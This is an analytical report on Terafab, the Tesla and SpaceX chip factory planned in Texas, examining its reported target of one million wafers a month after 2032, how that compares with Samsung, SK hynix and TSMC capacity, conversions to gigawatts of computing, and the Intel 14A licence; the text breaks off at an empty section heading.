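# Terafab's target of one million wafers a month after 2032

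## What was reported in November 2026 and what the figures measure

Terafab is a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX, both led by Elon Musk, plan to build in Texas. In autumn 2026 Terafab informally told Japanese makers of chip-making equipment that it aims to process one million wafers a month after 2032. A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, and the industry usually measures a factory's capacity by the number of wafers it can start or process each month. About 700,000 of Terafab's million wafers would carry memory chips, and more than 300,000 would carry logic chips, which perform computations.

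These are very large numbers for a project that has never run a big chip plant. Terafab's memory plan alone would match the estimated capacity of Samsung, the world's largest maker of DRAM (the fast working memory of computers), at 650,000 to 700,000 DRAM wafers a month. Several headlines led with that comparison. The arithmetic is about right, but the comparison gives a rather misleading picture of the 2030s because of what a wafer count measures.

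### How the figure reached the press

Nikkei, the Japanese business daily, reported the target, and by 10 November 2026 outlets in South Korea, Taiwan, China, Ukraine and the United States had carried it too. The fullest of these later reports is 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026), on a Chinese financial site. It says that Terafab gave the numbers to Japanese equipment makers informally during the autumn, and that several of Terafab's purchasing managers visited Japan in early November to discuss deliveries. The site adds its own comment that the million wafers are a ten-year vision and that nobody has placed orders for them. That seems fair, since an informal figure commits Terafab to nothing, and a buyer that hopes its suppliers will expand to serve it has good reason to give a large number.

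The number of outlets adds little to the evidence, since most of their reports trace back to Nikkei. Korean reporters may have had their own sources. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* credits Financial News, a Korean paper, and does not mention Nikkei. Hsiao (2026), in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*, also reports that Terafab is courting Korean as well as Japanese suppliers, and mentions suppliers and analysts who doubt both the schedule and the demand. But the Korean and Japanese versions give identical figures, including the split between memory and logic, so it is safer to count them as one report.

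Some details became more definite as the report was repeated. InternetUA's *Terafab Маска планує вийти на масштаби Samsung із виробництва чипів* (2026), a Ukrainian article that credits Nikkei, attributes the 700,000 and 300,000 figures to project documentation. The fuller Chinese account attributes them only to an informal remark to suppliers.

The reports also differ on the date. 金融界 and Tom's Hardware both have "after 2032", but a second 金融界 article, *传特斯拉(TSLA.US)与SpaceX(SPCX.US)规划Terafab月产百万片晶圆 可行性遭质疑* (2026), has "from 2032". *马斯克Terafab目标曝光*, from the technology site 钛媒体, puts the million wafers in 2032 itself, and InternetUA has "by 2032". Translation may account for part of this. The Japanese word 以降, common in business plans, covers the year named and everything later, so if Nikkei's Japanese text used it, a translator could fairly write "from 2032" and, a little more loosely, "after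 2032". That would not explain "by 2032", which makes 2032 the latest date instead of the earliest.

Because the target is for "after 2032", it has no deadline. Terafab could reach one million wafers a month in 2033 or in 2045 and still meet it, and there is no date by which it will clearly have missed it. Reaching one million by the end of 2032 would require extraordinarily fast growth. Musk wants volume production to begin in the second half of 2028, which would leave Terafab between four and four and a half years. It would have to add 220,000 to 250,000 wafers a month of new capacity every year. Samsung, with decades of experience, added 130,000 during the chip boom of 2022, according to an article in the Korean trade paper ETNews cited in *Samsung Reportedly Plans 200K 1c DRAM Wafers/Month by 2026* (2025), by the market-research firm TrendForce.

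"After 2032" is better supported because it appears in the most detailed secondhand account of Nikkei's report and in the American article that got the report through the Korean paper.

### Who is behind Terafab

Hong (2026), in *Everything’s bigger in Texas*, identifies the builder as Terafab AI, LLC. Bits&Chips, a trade publication, describes the project as a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX, and adds that SpaceX has absorbed xAI, Musk's artificial-intelligence company. The two owners would also be the main customers. Tesla wants processors for its cars and for Optimus, its humanoid robot, and SpaceX wants them for data centres that it hopes to put in orbit. All of these machines also need memory beside their processors, so the project, which was first aimed at AI processors, now allocates seven in ten wafers to memory. The million-wafer goal dates from Musk's launch of the project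 in March 2026. The site is in Grimes County, Texas, where, according to Dezeen's *Elon Musk reveals plans for world’s largest building*, a single building would house manufacturing, packaging and testing.

### How a wafer becomes chips

A factory that makes chips on wafers is called a "fab", short for fabrication plant. News stories that say a fab "produces" wafers are slightly imprecise, because specialist suppliers grow the silicon and slice it into discs. The fab buys these blank discs and builds circuits on them. Modern fabs use wafers 300 mm across, also called 12-inch wafers.

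ARC WATCHING's *日本の先端半導体の現在地* (2026), a Japanese survey of the industry, divides manufacturing into a front end and a back end. In the front end, the fab forms transistors and wiring on the wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, project a pattern onto the resist through a mask, and etch away the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, or inspect the result. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and a wafer usually spends months on the line. The finest patterns need an EUV scanner, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these scanners.

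The back end of chipmaking, called packaging, starts when a saw cuts the finished wafer into separate chips. The manufacturer then mounts each chip on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of a computer, and tests the finished part. AI hardware depends on advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips so closely that they operate as one unit.

Chipmakers improve the front end in generations called process nodes. A node's name, such as "2 nm" or "14A", is a convention, and no part of a 2 nm chip has to measure two nanometres. A smaller size in the name generally means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Electrek, an American electric-vehicle news site, reported in March that Tesla was aiming to make Terafab's logic chips at 2 nm, the most advanced node then entering commercial production.

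Chips also differ by function. 経済産業省 (2026), Japan's economy ministry, distinguishes among others between processors, which handle advanced calculation, and memory, which stores information. Terafab plans to make both. Its logic chips would be mainly AI processors. "Memory" is a wider word than it looks, and covers at least three products:

- DRAM holds the data that a processor is working on at the moment, and loses it when the power goes off.
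- HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly.
- Flash memory, of which the main type is NAND, keeps its contents without power. Phones and data centres use it for storage.

A fab cannot simply switch a line from processors to DRAM because they require different manufacturing processes, as 金融界 points out about Terafab. The million wafers are therefore the sum of two capacities, which Terafab would have to build and learn to run separately.

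### What a wafer count leaves out

Wafers a month is a measure of processed silicon. How many chips come out depends first on their size. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a chip of area *A*, a common approximation for the number of whole chips is

N ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area. The second subtracts the incomplete chips at the wafer's round edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 65 whole chips if they are large AI processors of 800 mm², or about 930 if they are small memory chips of 70 mm².

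Some of those chips will not work. The share that do is called the yield, and it can matter as much as the wafer count, but Terafab's informal target does not include one. If all of Terafab's 300,000 logic wafers a month carried 800 mm² processors, they would hold about 19.5 million processors. About 17.6 million would work at a yield of 90%, but only 11.7 million at 60%. One fab can therefore have 50% more chips to sell than another with the same nominal capacity, although both pay for every wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up* makes a similar argument about Rapidus, a new chipmaker backed by the Japanese state. It argues that a modest yield shortfall can be treated as a development cost at 6,000 wafers a month, but that at 25,000 each percentage point directly affects profit and customers' confidence.

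Capacity is also a maximum. A fab that can start a million wafers a month starts fewer when customers order less or when machines are down for repair.

### The target beside present capacities

The reports that follow Nikkei most closely compare Terafab with Rapidus, which plans to open its fab at Chitose, Hokkaido, with 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within the first year. Terafab's target of one million is forty times that. But Rapidus intends to make logic chips and no DRAM, so a fairer comparison counts only Terafab's logic wafers, which would be at least twelve times Rapidus's 25,000. Even this compares two plans, since Rapidus does not expect full-scale production before 2028. The 25,000 figure is also small for the industry. Tom's Hardware calls it a modest goal for a mid-sized fab, though a hard one for a newcomer.

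TSMC of Taiwan, the largest maker of chips designed by other firms, is a more demanding comparison. According to Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026*, TSMC's annual capacity passed 17 million wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month. That figure is in 12-inch equivalents. TSMC also runs older fabs that use smaller wafers, and an 8-inch wafer counts as 0.44 because it has 44% of the area of a 12-inch one. The total is consistent with Electrek's estimate in March that Terafab's full target equals roughly 70% of TSMC's entire output.

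That percentage mixes logic and DRAM, though, and TSMC makes logic chips and does not sell DRAM. Terafab's 300,000 logic wafers a month come to about a fifth of TSMC's total. But much of that total is made on older, easier processes. One fab in Hsinchu, for instance, works at 0.15 to 0.10 micrometres, many generations behind 2 nm. If Terafab means to make all its logic wafers at the leading edge, the better comparison is with TSMC's 2 nm capacity, which Blackridge Research expects to reach nearly 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Terafab would then be planning about three times TSMC's capacity at its newest node. By the 2030s TSMC will have more 2 nm capacity, and 2 nm will no longer be the newest node.

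The relays compare the target with Samsung's current memory capacity, which they put at 650,000 to 700,000 DRAM wafers a month. The same range appeared in November 2025 in an ETNews estimate relayed by TrendForce. It is a press estimate, not a figure disclosed by Samsung. It may not have come from Nikkei's article either, because in the fullest Chinese relay the passage based on Nikkei makes the comparison with Rapidus, and Samsung appears only in the site's own introduction. TrendForce's *SK hynix Advances DRAM and NAND Roadmap* (2026) cites a figure from the Korean outlet The Elec of around 550,000 DRAM wafers a month for SK hynix, the second-largest Korean producer.

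| Existing or planned capacity | Wafers a month | Comparable part of Terafab's target | Terafab as a multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, Chitose, after its first year (plan) | 25,000 | 300,000 logic | 12 | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC, all nodes, 2025 | 1.4 million | 300,000 logic | 0.2 | Blackridge Research |
| TSMC, 2 nm, end of 2026 (forecast) | nearly 100,000 | 300,000 logic | 3 | Blackridge Research |
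| Samsung, DRAM (estimate of November 2025) | 650,000–700,000 | 700,000 memory, if all DRAM | 1.0–1.1 | TrendForce |
| SK hynix, DRAM, mid-2026 | about 550,000 | 700,000 memory, if all DRAM | 1.3 | TrendForce |

### Why "as big as Samsung" is only roughly right

The claim that 700,000 wafers would rival Samsung's DRAM capacity assumes that all of them would be DRAM. Tom's Hardware states this assumption, but most outlets that relayed the comparison leave it out. Terafab's informal figure is for "memory", which may include flash. *Terafab's Memory Wall* (2026), by the chip analysis firm TechInsights, gives some reason to think it does, because it divides the memory that Musk's computing goal would require into HBM, DRAM and NAND flash. It is not known whether Terafab would make all three or buy some of them. If one memory wafer in five went to flash, 560,000 would remain for DRAM, and the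 comparison would have to be with SK hynix instead of Samsung. A heavy emphasis on HBM, which 金融界 expects, would not affect the comparison in the same way, because HBM consists of DRAM chips and uses DRAM wafers.

The same number of DRAM wafers can yield different amounts of memory. Newer DRAM generations store more on each wafer, and Samsung's total includes both old and new ones. In late 2025, Samsung was aiming to produce 200,000 wafers a month of its newest generation, 1c, by the end of 2026, about a third of its output. A newcomer that started with an older process or a poor yield could process as many wafers as Samsung but ship much less memory.

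The comparison sets Terafab's target for some time after 2032 beside Samsung's figure for 2025, and Samsung is adding capacity. Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* that the company had shut an old flash fab at its Hwaseong campus and was expanding DRAM production there, with general-purpose DRAM capacity due to rise about 15% by the end of 2026. Larger additions are planned for later. In July, 권 (2026) reported in *AI 메모리 수요 폭증…삼성·SK·마이크론·CXMT '속도전'* that Samsung's P5 fab at Pyeongtaek may start up in 2028, and that the company is trying to bring forward the first fab at a new Yongin site from 2031 to 2029. If Samsung keeps close to these dates, both fabs will be running before the earliest year in which Terafab hopes to make a million wafers a month.

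SK hynix wants to expand from 550,000 DRAM wafers a month to roughly one million by 2030, according to a report in The Elec relayed by TrendForce. A single fab at Yongin should supply about 360,000 of the increase. The company's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has told Nikkei that it means to triple its wafer output by 2034. These too are plans reported in the press, and chipmakers do postpone fabs when prices fall, as Samsung did when it suspended work on P5 for two years. But SK hynix would be expanding existing production with a process that already works. If it keeps to its timetable, Terafab's 700,000 memory wafers a month, even if every one were DRAM, would equal about 70% of what SK hynix, the second-largest Korean producer, expects to have in 2030.

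## The March 2026 announcement and the goal of a terawatt of chips a year

The goal of one million wafers a month was already a year old when the Japanese report appeared. Musk gave it on 6 November 2025, at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in Texas. China Daily (2025) reported him telling shareholders that even the best case he could extrapolate for his suppliers' output was "still not enough", so Tesla would probably have to build a gigantic fab of its own. He did not explain how, but he said the fab would start at least 100,000 wafers a month. EVwire, a site that covers electric vehicles, recorded his next remark as "that's one of ten in a complex". Ten such fabs would start a million wafers a month, and both TechSpot and Just Auto reported the plan as 100,000 wafers a month at first and one million eventually.

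Accounts that date the million-wafer figure to the project's launch in March 2026 are therefore off by four months. The November 2026 report added a date, "after 2032", and a split between memory and logic.

Musk repeated the warning about suppliers on Tesla's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025. According to the newsletter savvymonk, he told investors that the capacity available from TSMC, Samsung and Micron would reach its limit within three to four years.

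### The launch on 21 March 2026

Musk announced the project on X a few hours before presenting it that evening at a disused power plant in Austin, with the governor of Texas in the audience. His post, which Rhodes quotes in *SpaceX and Tesla announce TERAFAB project*, set a goal of more than a terawatt of computing a year, about 80% of it for space and 20% for the ground.

Work would start in Austin with a small "advanced technology fab", a pilot line able to make both logic and memory chips, package and test them, and produce the masks. Musk wanted all of this in one place for speed. A designer in California may now send a design to Taiwan, have the test wafers assembled in Malaysia and wait weeks for measurements, and any change to the mask means repeating the whole process. *Terafab: One Terawatt of Compute Per Year*, an essay by an engineer who used to work on EUV at ASML, accepts that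 a single campus could cut this cycle from months to weeks. Musk thinks the gain is about tenfold. The engineer thinks anything from twofold to tenfold is arguable, and points out that faster design does not increase production volume, which the terawatt goal depends on.

Terafab would make two kinds of chip. One would run trained AI models in Tesla's cars and Optimus robots. The other, for use in orbit, would draw more power and tolerate radiation. Terafab's website lists the AI5 and AI6 for cars and robots and the D3 for space. S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* (2026) describes two facilities, each making a single design.

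Some of Terafab's best-known details are less closely tied to the launch than the coverage suggests. Electrek's *Tesla and SpaceX announce $25B ‘Terafab’ chip factory* and SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk announces ambitious $20B Terafab project to manufacture chips* (2026) both list 2 nm technology and the rise from 100,000 to one million wafers among the announcements. But in his speech Musk spoke of terawatts, not wafers, and Carlson and Grush (2026), in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*, treat 2 nm as a detail he had given earlier. They also note that he gave no timeline for the facility or its output. The confusion matters little because all of these were still Musk's stated goals.

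Electrek and SiliconANGLE also report 100 to 200 billion chips a year, which cannot be right for this plant. A million wafers a month is 12 million a year, so each wafer would have to carry between 8,000 and 17,000 chips. Each chip could then cover no more than about 9 mm², compared with about 800 mm² for a large AI processor.

### Musk's case for building

At the launch, Musk estimated that the world produces about 20 gigawatts of AI computing a year, or 2% of the terawatt he wants. He said he had told Samsung, TSMC and Micron that he would buy everything they could make. Even so, he said, they would expand much more slowly than he would like. He gave this shortfall as the reason to build his own plant: "We need the chips, so we're going to build the Terafab."

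The point about suppliers has good independent support. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the same problem in an interview that month. A data centre takes less than a year to build and a fab takes two to three years, so chips become the limit once everyone is building data centres. Chipmakers have lived through several booms and busts, and most plan for less demand than their customers forecast. Patel's example is Google, which realised in 2025 that it needed many more AI processors and asked TSMC for them. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5 to 10% for 2026.

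Tesla depends on Samsung for its AI6 chip. In July 2025 the companies signed a $16.5 billion contract that runs to 2033. Samsung will make the chip at a new fab in Taylor, Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. The fab was long delayed, and Samsung's 2 nm process reportedly has a yield near 55%. The AI6 has slipped by about six months because of a late engineering run on that process. These delays give Tesla a reason to want its own fab, although a fab run by beginners is unlikely to have fewer. The contract is also small compared with the goal of a terawatt of chips a year. It averages about $2 billion a year, and Samsung's capacity goal for Taylor is 50,000 wafers a month, half of what Musk wants from the first of his ten fabs.

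Nearly all of the need is therefore in the future, and much of it depends on robots. Musk expects the world to make between one and ten billion humanoid robots a year, compared with about 100 million vehicles now, and wants Tesla to build a large share of them. w.media's *Musk unveils "Terafab" chip venture spanning Tesla, SpaceX, and xAI* (2026) reports estimates for smaller numbers of robots by Andrew Percoco, an analyst at Morgan Stanley. Ten million robots a year would need about 20 million chips, roughly six times what Tesla's cars use today. A hundred million robots, Musk's longer-term goal, would need more than 200 million.

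These chip counts convert easily into wafers. Suppose that each chip is as large as an 800 mm² AI processor, which is generous, and that every chip works. A wafer then holds about 65 of them:

- Tesla's cars today would use about 4,000 wafers a month.
- Ten million robots a year would use about 26,000.
- A hundred million robots a year would use about 256,000.

Chips for robots could use most of Terafab's 300,000 logic wafers only if Tesla sells as many robots each year as the world now makes vehicles. For ten million robots a year, a single fab the size of the one Samsung is building at Taylor would be enough.

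The 2% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Musk gets it by dividing the world's AI output by his own target, so it depends on the size of that target and would be 20% if he wanted a tenth as much. It also makes the industry look smaller than it is. Within days of the launch, the brokerage Bernstein put the world's capacity for memory and the most advanced logic at about 5 million wafers a month, which on its estimates is between 28% and 71% of the silicon a terawatt would need. Musk's figure is much lower because most of those wafers go into phones, computers and storage. Terafab cannot count on getting them, since the owners of those production lines have other customers.

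### What a terawatt of computing a year measures

Musk uses "a terawatt of compute per year" to mean enough new chips each year to draw a terawatt, or one trillion watts, when they all run. The unit measures electrical power, and only indirectly the amount of calculation. AI companies often measure data centres this way because they have trouble getting power, and because a gigawatt of a given generation of hardware corresponds to a fairly definite number of processors.

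Measuring output in terawatts means that making chips more efficient can lower a factory's output. If a new chip does the same work with half the power, a factory that makes the same number of chips halves its output in terawatts. In November 2025, Musk said Tesla's next chip would probably use about a third of the power of Nvidia's Blackwell (Republic World, 2025). That would be good for a robot's battery, but reaching a terawatt would take about three times as many of these chips as Blackwells.

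Musk wants to put most of the hardware in orbit because a terawatt of chips a year would need so much electricity. The United States uses about half a terawatt on average, a figure he gave on the podcast Cheeky Pint and again on a slide at the launch, which Zuhair reproduces in *Elon Musk Unveils TeraFab, the Next Step Towards a “Galactic Civilization”*. One year of Terafab's output would therefore need twice as much electricity as the country uses, and the next year's output would need as much again. Musk thinks Earth can absorb only 100 to 200 gigawatts of new chips a year. Even that would add demand equal to 20% to 40% of current American consumption each year.

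Musk argues that power is less of a problem in orbit. A solar panel there is unaffected by night, weather or seasons and collects at least five times as much energy as one on the ground. It needs little battery storage and no heavy glass or frame, and there are no neighbours to object to it. He expects space to become the cheaper place for AI within two to three years. Electrek replies that most credible experts see no connection between this idea and any near-term business.

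The launch requirements are easier to check than the economics. Musk assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, so a terawatt a year means lifting 10 million tons into orbit annually. At 200 tons a flight, the payload he expects from a future version of SpaceX's Starship rocket, that is about 137 launches a day. The small satellite he showed carries 100 kilowatts. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch one million data-centre satellites, which would hold 100 gigawatts in total if they were all this size. A terawatt a year would require 10 million such satellites annually, or one million if each carried a megawatt, as Musk expects later satellites to do.

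About 80% of the terawatt depends on all this. If launch costs do not fall far enough, what remains is the goal for Earth.

### From wafers to gigawatts

How much of a terawatt would one million wafers a month supply? Bernstein's assessment, by Stacy Rasgon's team, gives the best-known basis for an answer. According to Wallstreetcn's *Bernstein "Pours Cold Water"* (2026), a terawatt a year would take 7 to 18 million wafers a month, the output of 140 to 360 fabs of 50,000 wafers each, at a cost in the trillions of dollars. One million wafers a month would then yield

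1,000 GW ÷ 18 ≈ 56 GW, up to 1,000 GW ÷ 7 ≈ 143 GW a year.

The upper part of that range falls within the 100 to 200 gigawatts Musk wants for Earth, and the bottom is about half his minimum, so neither end leaves anything for space. On Bernstein's figures, a terawatt needs 7 to 18 plants that each make a million wafers a month, though press reports imply that one such plant would be enough.

Bernstein called its calculation very rough. The analysts assumed that Terafab's hardware would resemble Nvidia's. They assumed that each rack, the cabinet in which Nvidia sells its processors, would draw between 120 and 600 kilowatts, and calculated how many racks make a terawatt. They then counted the chips in each rack and converted them into wafers, based on assumptions about yield, the number of HBM stacks per main processor, and the size of the main processors (about 825 mm²) and supporting processors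 (about 800 mm²). They left out networking, optical, analog and power chips, so the full requirement would be higher.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims* and its longer *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* give more of the detail, but they must contain a mistake. They list 22.4 million wafers a year of main processors, 2.7 million of supporting processors and 15.8 million of HBM. That comes to 3.4 million wafers a month, which would fill 68 of Bernstein's fabs, but the same articles give 358. The figures match if the HBM figure is per month, because 15.8 million memory wafers plus 2.1 million logic wafers is 17.9 million a month, or almost exactly 358 fabs.

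The slip matters because it hides how many of the wafers are for memory. On the monthly reading, HBM accounts for 88% of the wafers at Bernstein's upper end. Tom's Hardware concluded that nine to twelve large memory fabs would be enough, but its own assumption of 150,000 wafers a month per fab gives about 105, before any allowance for yield. The site also objects that Bernstein chose the wrong size of fab, but fab size affects only the number of buildings and their cost, not the number of wafers.

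Patel reached a similar total by a different method. A gigawatt of Rubin, the Nvidia generation due in late 2026, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM, or 231,000 in all. At that rate, twelve million wafers a year would make about 52 gigawatts. His DRAM figure is close to the upper end of Bernstein's range, 190,000 wafers per gigawatt, which is further reason to think that the HBM number was monthly.

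Two other estimates count only logic wafers. The bank UBS, as cited in Tiger Brokers' *TSMC Reaps Huge Gains from AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimates that a gigawatt of Blackwell Ultra takes about 3,500 wafers a month, or 42,000 over a year, including those for networking chips. The former ASML engineer estimated 25 to 30 million wafers for a terawatt, based on Nvidia's GB200 rack, which draws 120 kilowatts and holds 72 processors.

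The November 2026 split allows a closer test, because a processor without memory is useless and the scarcer of the two sets the output.

| Estimate | Logic wafers per GW | GW a year from 300,000 logic wafers a month | Memory wafers per GW | GW a year from 700,000 memory wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, upper end | 25,000 | 143 | 190,000 | 44 |
| Patel | 61,000 | 59 | 170,000 | 49 |
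| UBS | 42,000 | 86 | not estimated | – |
| Former ASML engineer | 25,000–30,000 | 120–144 | not estimated | – |

In both estimates that cover memory, memory would limit Terafab's output to between 44 and 49 gigawatts a year. Patel's mix is 74% memory, near the 70% in Terafab's reported plan. This suggests, but does not prove, that someone based the plan's split on the needs of an AI system.

Fifty gigawatts a year would still be two and a half times what Musk says the world makes now. According to Patel, it is also about what Sam Altman of OpenAI wants each year by the end of the decade.

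### Which assumptions would close the gap

The estimates assume Nvidia's designs, and Terafab means to make its own. Perhaps a different chip could get a terawatt out of a million wafers. On the logic side the yearly output in watts is

P = 12 · W · n · y · w / k

where *W* is the number of logic wafers a month, *n* the chips on each wafer, *y* the yield, *k* the number of large chips in each finished processor, and *w* the power that the rack draws per processor. The former ASML engineer's values are 69 chips a wafer, a yield of 70%, two chips per processor and 1,670 watts. With 300,000 wafers a month they give about 145 gigawatts, so a terawatt would need an improvement of nearly seven times. Memory has a similar formula, with the number of good HBM stacks per wafer in place of *n* and *y*, and stacks per processor in place of *k*. It would need an improvement of 20 times or more on Patel's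 and Bernstein's figures.

**Yield** can contribute little. If every chip worked, logic output would rise by a factor of 1.4.

Fitting more **chips per wafer** contributes even less. Smaller chips waste less of the wafer's edge and a smaller share of them are defective, but each draws less power, so the watts per wafer hardly change.

**Raising the watts per chip** is more promising, but only if it doesn't take more silicon. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 drew 700 watts and its B200 of 2024 drew 1,200, but the B200 contains two large chips where the H100 had one, so the power per chip fell. Rubin raises it to roughly 1,000 watts. To reach a terawatt from 300,000 logic wafers a month, each 800 mm² chip would have to account for 4,000 watts at a perfect yield, or nearly 6,000 at 70%. A satellite would have to radiate all of that heat away. The engineer's figure of 1,670 watts per processor includes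 a share of everything else in the rack. If Musk counts only the processor's own 1,200 watts, a terawatt needs 39% more processors.

Memory per processor makes the largest difference. The chips in a car or robot may need much less memory than a data-centre processor, and newer, denser DRAM would also help. But even if Terafab needed no memory and used the full million wafers for logic, it would make about 200 gigawatts of chips a year on Patel's figures and 480 on Bernstein's, both less than half of the terawatt goal.

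So no single change is enough, and the combinations that would be enough require hardware unlike anything now on sale. Bernstein's analysts wrote that Musk might have some unexpected technical route in mind, that they did not know what it would be, and that they would not easily dismiss him.

Musk's other figures, ten million tons a year in orbit and a terawatt of new solar panels, make sense only if the chips draw a terawatt. A million wafers a month could meet the goal if it were read more loosely, as the amount of computing a terawatt of today's hardware would do. The former ASML engineer suggests that chips may do 10 to 30 times as much computing per watt in ten years. Musk would then need only 30 to 100 gigawatts of them, which is about what a million wafers might supply.

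The engineer thinks Musk chose the number to attract talent and capital, as he did with Mars. Jon Peddie, a graphics-chip analyst, also sees the plan as a bargaining tool, since a customer that threatens to build its own fab may get better treatment from TSMC. Musk's record with such targets is mixed. Electrek reports that in 2020 he promised three terawatt-hours of Tesla battery cells a year by 2030, and estimates that Tesla has reached about 2% of its original volume goal. The engineer thinks Terafab could realistically aim for at most 50 to 100 gigawatts a year, built up over a decade, and that this would depend on Intel's newest manufacturing processes.

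## The pilot line, Intel and the difficulty of learning to make chips

Terafab will start with a pilot line on the campus of Tesla's car factory in Austin. Its planned capacity is 3,000 wafers a month, or 0.3% of the eventual target. Bloomberg reported the figure on 16 April 2026, when the project was still collecting price quotes and had placed no firm orders (Negishi, Ludlow and colleagues, *Musk asks suppliers to move at ‘light speed’ on new chipmaking plan*). On Tesla's earnings call six days later, the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said Tesla had begun placing orders for the plant. Musk put its cost at about $3 billion and its capacity at "maybe a few thousand wafers per month" (Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

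Tesla will build this line, and SpaceX will build the first phase of the large fab. Musk said the two companies had not yet settled the rest. Both boards must approve any agreement between the companies, and independent directors review each agreement to protect both companies' shareholders.

### What the pilot line is for

Musk wants the pilot line partly for experiments. He spoke of "new physics" and ideas for radically better chips, and called them long shots. He also wants to test whether a process would work in production, which he said takes a few thousand wafers a month.

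The reason is that many faults are rare. Suppose a sticking valve ruins one wafer in a thousand. Engineers who run 3,000 wafers a month will see the fault about three times a month and can look for a pattern. In a laboratory that runs 25 wafers a month, they would see it about once every three years.

Production tests and experiments compete for the same machines. A production test needs the process to stay the same for weeks, but an experiment changes it. Logic and memory will also have to share the 3,000 wafers.

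The electronics trade site I-Connect007 reported in August that Tesla had broken ground on the building earlier in 2026. According to AlphaSense's *Tesla Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the third-quarter call, Musk expects to start commissioning machines there in the first half of 2027 and thinks real production is likely in late 2028. Alex (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*, gives 2027 as the target for a test chip. That leaves at most a year between the first working machine and the first finished chip, which may be enough time for a simple test circuit but hardly for an AI processor.

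### Hiring

Tesla advertised for process, integration and silicon engineers within days of the March launch, according to *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* (Rumage, 2026). Negishi and colleagues reported that by mid-April Tesla had made offers to engineers at Samsung, TSMC and Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making equipment.

Tesla's first senior hire for Terafab to become public was Gary Jiang, who joined as director after nearly 18 years in manufacturing at Intel. Li reported the move on 1 July (*Tesla taps Intel 18A veteran to lead Terafab chip project in Texas*, 2026). Jiang had worked on 18A, Intel's newest process in volume production. Shilov thinks Tesla probably chose him to bring up 14A, the next process (*Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups*, 2026).

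Terafab most lacks experience in starting up a fab, so this looks like a sensible hire. But no single engineer knows a whole process, so Terafab also needs many specialists in etching, deposition, lithography and the other steps.

### What Intel has agreed to do

Intel announced in a post on X on 7 April 2026 that it was joining the project. It said it would help "refactor silicon fab technology", and that its ability to design, make and package chips would bring the terawatt goal closer. Engadget, in *Intel gets on board with Musk's Terafab project* (2026), took this to mean that Intel would build the fab for Musk. Tom's Hardware (2026) pointed out that Intel had not explained how it would help.

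Intel could play several different roles. As a foundry, it would make Tesla's chips in its own fabs, leaving Terafab almost nothing to learn about manufacturing. It could instead license its process to Terafab and provide the instructions. Terafab would then run the process in its own building and would have a great deal to learn. Intel could also equip a fab and hand it over in working order.

On the April call, Musk said that Terafab planned to use Intel's 14A process. He admitted that Intel had not finished developing it, but expected it to be fairly mature by the time Terafab grew large. The next day, UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri asked Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, whether this was an ordinary foundry deal, a process licence, or a plan to "turn the keys over on an entire fab". According to the transcript, *INTC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Tan replied that it was "a very broad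 relationship" and that he would give updates later. His prepared remarks, published in Tan and Zinsner's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), were no more specific, and mentioned looking for unconventional ways to make chip manufacturing more efficient. Tom's Hardware thought a licence likely, but noted that neither side had confirmed one.

SpaceX was more careful in the filing for its stock-market listing in May. It disclosed only "a general framework" with Tesla, leaving timelines, milestones and spending to later agreements, and warned that neither Tesla nor Intel had any obligation to stay in the project (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

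In October, Tan confirmed that Intel was staying, that Terafab would license 14A, and that Musk's team would build and operate the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, also reported that Intel had reaffirmed the 14A deal and that Musk wanted to run Terafab himself. This arrangement leaves Terafab with more to learn than any of the alternatives would.

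Neither company appears to have disclosed what the licence costs, whether Intel's engineers will work in the Texas plant, or which of them will own any improvements. 14A is a process for logic chips, so Terafab cannot use it to make the memory that would fill seven in ten of its wafers.

### Copying a process that is still changing

Intel's schedule for 14A overlaps with Terafab's. In July, in their second-quarter *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, Tan and Zinsner (2026) said they expected risk production of Intel's own 14A chips in the second half of 2027 and high volumes in 2028. Risk production means the first runs on a process that the manufacturer has not yet fully qualified. If Tesla installs machines in Austin in early 2027, it will be trying to reproduce 14A before Intel has reached risk production.

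Designers must also wait for the process design kit, a set of rules and models that describes what the process can make, before they can finish a chip. Intel had completed version 0.5 for 14A by July and expected version 0.9 in October. Tan had told analysts in April that customers start to decide on products and volumes at version 0.9.

The overlap is a problem mainly for a start in 2028 and matters less for the million-wafer target. By 2032 Intel should have had about four years of volume production on 14A, and Terafab could benefit from what Intel learned if the licence covers later improvements.

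### Revising a chip in one building

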